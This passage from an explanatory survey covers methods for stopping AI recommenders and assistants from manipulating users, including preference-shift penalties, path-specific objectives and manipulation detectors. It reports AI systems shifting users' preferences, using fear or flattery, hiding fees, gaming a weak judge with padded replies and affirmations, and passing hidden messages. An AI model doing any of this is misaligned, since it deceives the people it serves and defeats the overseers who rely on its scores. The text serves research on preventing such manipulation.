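| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced engagement, as measured by users' current preferences, by about 30%, but the recommender served users well by all three standards. Without the penalty, it left them with items that their earlier selves would have found worthless.

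Those figures come from training on the simulated users themselves. A company would have to rely on the learned model of its users, so Carroll and colleagues tried that too. They compared the sum of the three scores that the model predicted with the sum the recommender actually earned. With the penalty, the model predicted 15.15, close to the real figure of 15.52. Without the penalty, it predicted 7.17 and the real figure was 3.36. The model still ranked the two recommenders correctly, but it predicted more than double the real score for the one that changed people most. The predictions could badly mislead a developer who used them to decide whether a recommender was safe enough, rather than which of two was safer.

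The researchers built the simulation so that planning ahead would lead to manipulation, and they don't claim that every real platform has this property. The penalty also applies to good changes in preferences that weren't on the list of safe ones, and it misses lies that don't change preferences. For example, if the assistant hides the withdrawal penalty, the user still wants the same thing but gets something else.

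Kanwal and Tran's 2026 proposal, covered earlier, replaces the weighted penalty with a fixed limit on influence, but it still needs a baseline. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting. This defence requires users to notice the drift, and those who trust their savings assistant may not.

### Ignoring the path through the person

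A penalty discourages any change in preferences, whether or not the AI gains from it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove the gain and leave the rest alone. Designers first mark part of the world as delicate, meaning that it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. A user's political views are an example. The designers then choose a default action $\bar a$ and predict how the delicate part, $Z$, would develop after it. The agent scores every possible action $a$ as

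$$U(a, Z_{\bar a})$$

so it counts the real effects of its action on everything else, but calculates as if $Z$ had developed by default.

They illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. The new agent scores each action as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long way. If the person has fallen in for some other reason, the agent sees this and takes the short path. (It apparently doesn't occur to the agent to help.)

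The savings assistant's designers could mark the user's preferences as delicate and make the plain explanation the default. A pitch that made the user love locked plans would then score as though the user's preferences had not changed. Farquhar and colleagues point out that several earlier proposals, including the counterfactual remedy for riggable learning, are special cases of their method.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome, under the paper's definition of intention, only if a chain of causes runs from the agent's decision through that outcome to the agent's reward. Cutting the chain that runs through a change in a person therefore removes the agent's intention to cause that change, though the change may still happen.

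In a second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues simulated recommenders for ten types of user and ten types of article, where users became more interested in whatever they saw. The new objective slowed the drift in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing the incentive to influence people keeps them safe only if accidental influence is unlikely to hurt them, which Farquhar and colleagues say is hard to prove.

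The method also requires predicting what would have happened to the person after the default action. Experiments alone can't reveal this beyond a single step, so the designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

Marking what is delicate is harder in conversation than in the grid or the recommender, because everything an adviser does for a user passes through the user's mind. If designers mark only preferences as delicate, the assistant can still raise its score by giving the user false beliefs or frightening them. If they mark beliefs as well, the assistant no longer gains by explaining the fees, because its score is calculated as if the user had learned only what the default would have taught them. The designers would have to separate the paths that carry information from those that carry fear, but a single sentence about heating can carry both.

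### Asking people the AI hasn't influenced

Someone who hasn't heard a pitch can judge what it promotes by their original standards. Having a second person read the conversation doesn't achieve this, because they read the pitch too and can be misled by it, as the paid judges were in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

One proposal is to show the evaluator only a conversation's predicted effect on the user. A model of how people's preferences develop would predict how the conversation will change the user's preferences. The evaluator would read a description of those preferences before and after, and training would penalise changes the evaluator rejects. If a video feed is likely to radicalise someone, the evaluator can reject that change without watching any of the videos.

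The proposal did not include an experiment, but parts of it exist. Carroll and colleagues suggest that designers look at plots of predicted preferences before releasing a recommender. In their simulation, the learned model predicted fairly well how the preferences of 1,000 users would drift if they were shown random items, although it had never been trained on data from a random recommender.

Predictions about real conversations are much worse. The language models that Shen and colleagues tested did little or no better than assuming that nobody changes their mind. An evaluator relying on such forecasts would often approve of changes of mind that won't happen and miss real ones.

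Evaluators who see only the effect on the user also can't tell how the assistant produced it. "This user will care more about security" could describe someone who was frightened, or someone who learned how little the state pension pays. An evaluator who doesn't know about the pension may reject the change even though the user had a good reason for it. Adding a short, neutral account of what the user learned would help, as long as the assistant doesn't write it. Evaluation also takes time, which is practical if the developer trains in large batches but not if the assistant learns from each conversation as it happens.

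### Training on judgements of manipulation

Many developers would find it more natural to collect examples of manipulation, train a detector on people's judgements of them, and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the detector flags a response. Shapira and colleagues consider this relatively straightforward for sycophancy if the detector is reliable, and they cite earlier work in which such penalties reduced sycophancy.

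A small calculation shows how much depends on reliability. In the example from earlier, 87% of users approved after the frightening pitch and 26% after the plain one. Suppose a thumbs-up is worth 1, and the detector flags the frightening pitch with probability $p_f$ and the plain explanation with probability $p_e$. A penalty of $\lambda$ per flag makes the plain explanation the better choice only if

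$$\lambda\,(p_f - p_e) > 0.87 - 0.26 = 0.61$$

If the detector flags 90% of frightening pitches and 10% of plain explanations, a penalty of 0.77 is enough to make the plain explanation score higher on average. If it flags 52% of frightening pitches and 48% of plain explanations, the penalty has to exceed 15. The plain explanation then loses more than 7 points on average to false alarms, and the assistant scores higher with an empty pleasantry that the detector never flags.

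Current detectors may be closer to the second case. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), two of its authors independently labelled 100 chatbot replies. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.352 to 0.486. A language model classifier's agreement with them was 0.010 to 0.106, so the researchers abandoned it and used the manipulative chatbot's own record of its tactics. The task was hard because it required inferring tactics and hidden incentives from the text alone. A detector that only had to spot a hidden penalty might do better.

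Even a fairly good detector can become less reliable once an assistant trains against it. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) used a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to judge how well other models imitated human conversation. The trained models learned to write very long replies, ask needless questions and repeatedly affirm the other speaker. When the researchers filtered out some of these tricks and added a reward for suitable length, new tricks appeared. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that had been too expensive to use in training. A developer could likewise keep a strong judge out of training and use it to check whether the assistant has improved or has only learned to score well with the weaker one.

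Benchmarks can supply judgements too, but their design affects what an assistant would learn from them. *CogManip* (2026) rates 13 models in long conversations, with versions of GPT-4o playing both the user and the judge, so a tactic that GPT-4o doesn't recognise could go unnoticed by both. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses human participants in three countries and measures separately how often a model shows manipulative cues and how much it changes what people believe and do. Training on judgements of the text addresses only the cues, so an assistant could drop the recognisable tactics and still influence people by other means.

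Developers should also collect examples from many kinds of task, since a detector trained on sales conversations may miss manipulation in debates. Zaman and colleagues found the most extreme behaviour only when the prompt explicitly permitted it, which suggests that examples written to provoke manipulation may differ from what an ordinary savings assistant does.

Penalties can also suppress too much. An assistant that learns never to give way to users will avoid sycophancy, but it may also dismiss a user who correctly points out that it misread the fees. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that reducing users' influence on a model in this way can make it less reliable. The training examples should therefore include users who are right, so that the assistant learns to respond to evidence rather than pressure.

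### Matching the remedy to the fault

These methods can be combined, though some interfere with each other. A developer who uses stepwise approval shouldn't also reward each step by its simulated outcome, since that brought back the hidden messages in the loan experiment. The developer could still use simulated outcomes to audit the overseer between training runs. Hindsight ratings combine more easily with penalties on preference shifts, because the ratings catch the hidden withdrawal fee and the penalties catch the change in the user's priorities.

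| Remedy | Fault it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings after simulated consequences | False belief and short-sighted rating | Changed standards, and bad methods that lead to good results |
| Stepwise approval by an overseer who looks ahead | Steering of the learning process over several steps, and short-sighted rating | Fear or flattery in a single message, and persuasion of the overseer |
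| Penalties on preference shifts | Changed preference | Lies that leave preferences alone |
| Objectives that ignore the path through the person | Changed preference or steering of the learning process, depending on what designers mark as delicate | Accidental influence, and any path designers didn't mark |
| Evaluators who see only the predicted shift | Changed preference | Errors in the prediction, and methods the evaluator can't see |
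| Penalties from learned judgements of manipulation | False belief, where the text reveals the deception | Tactics the detector misses or the assistant learns to disguise |
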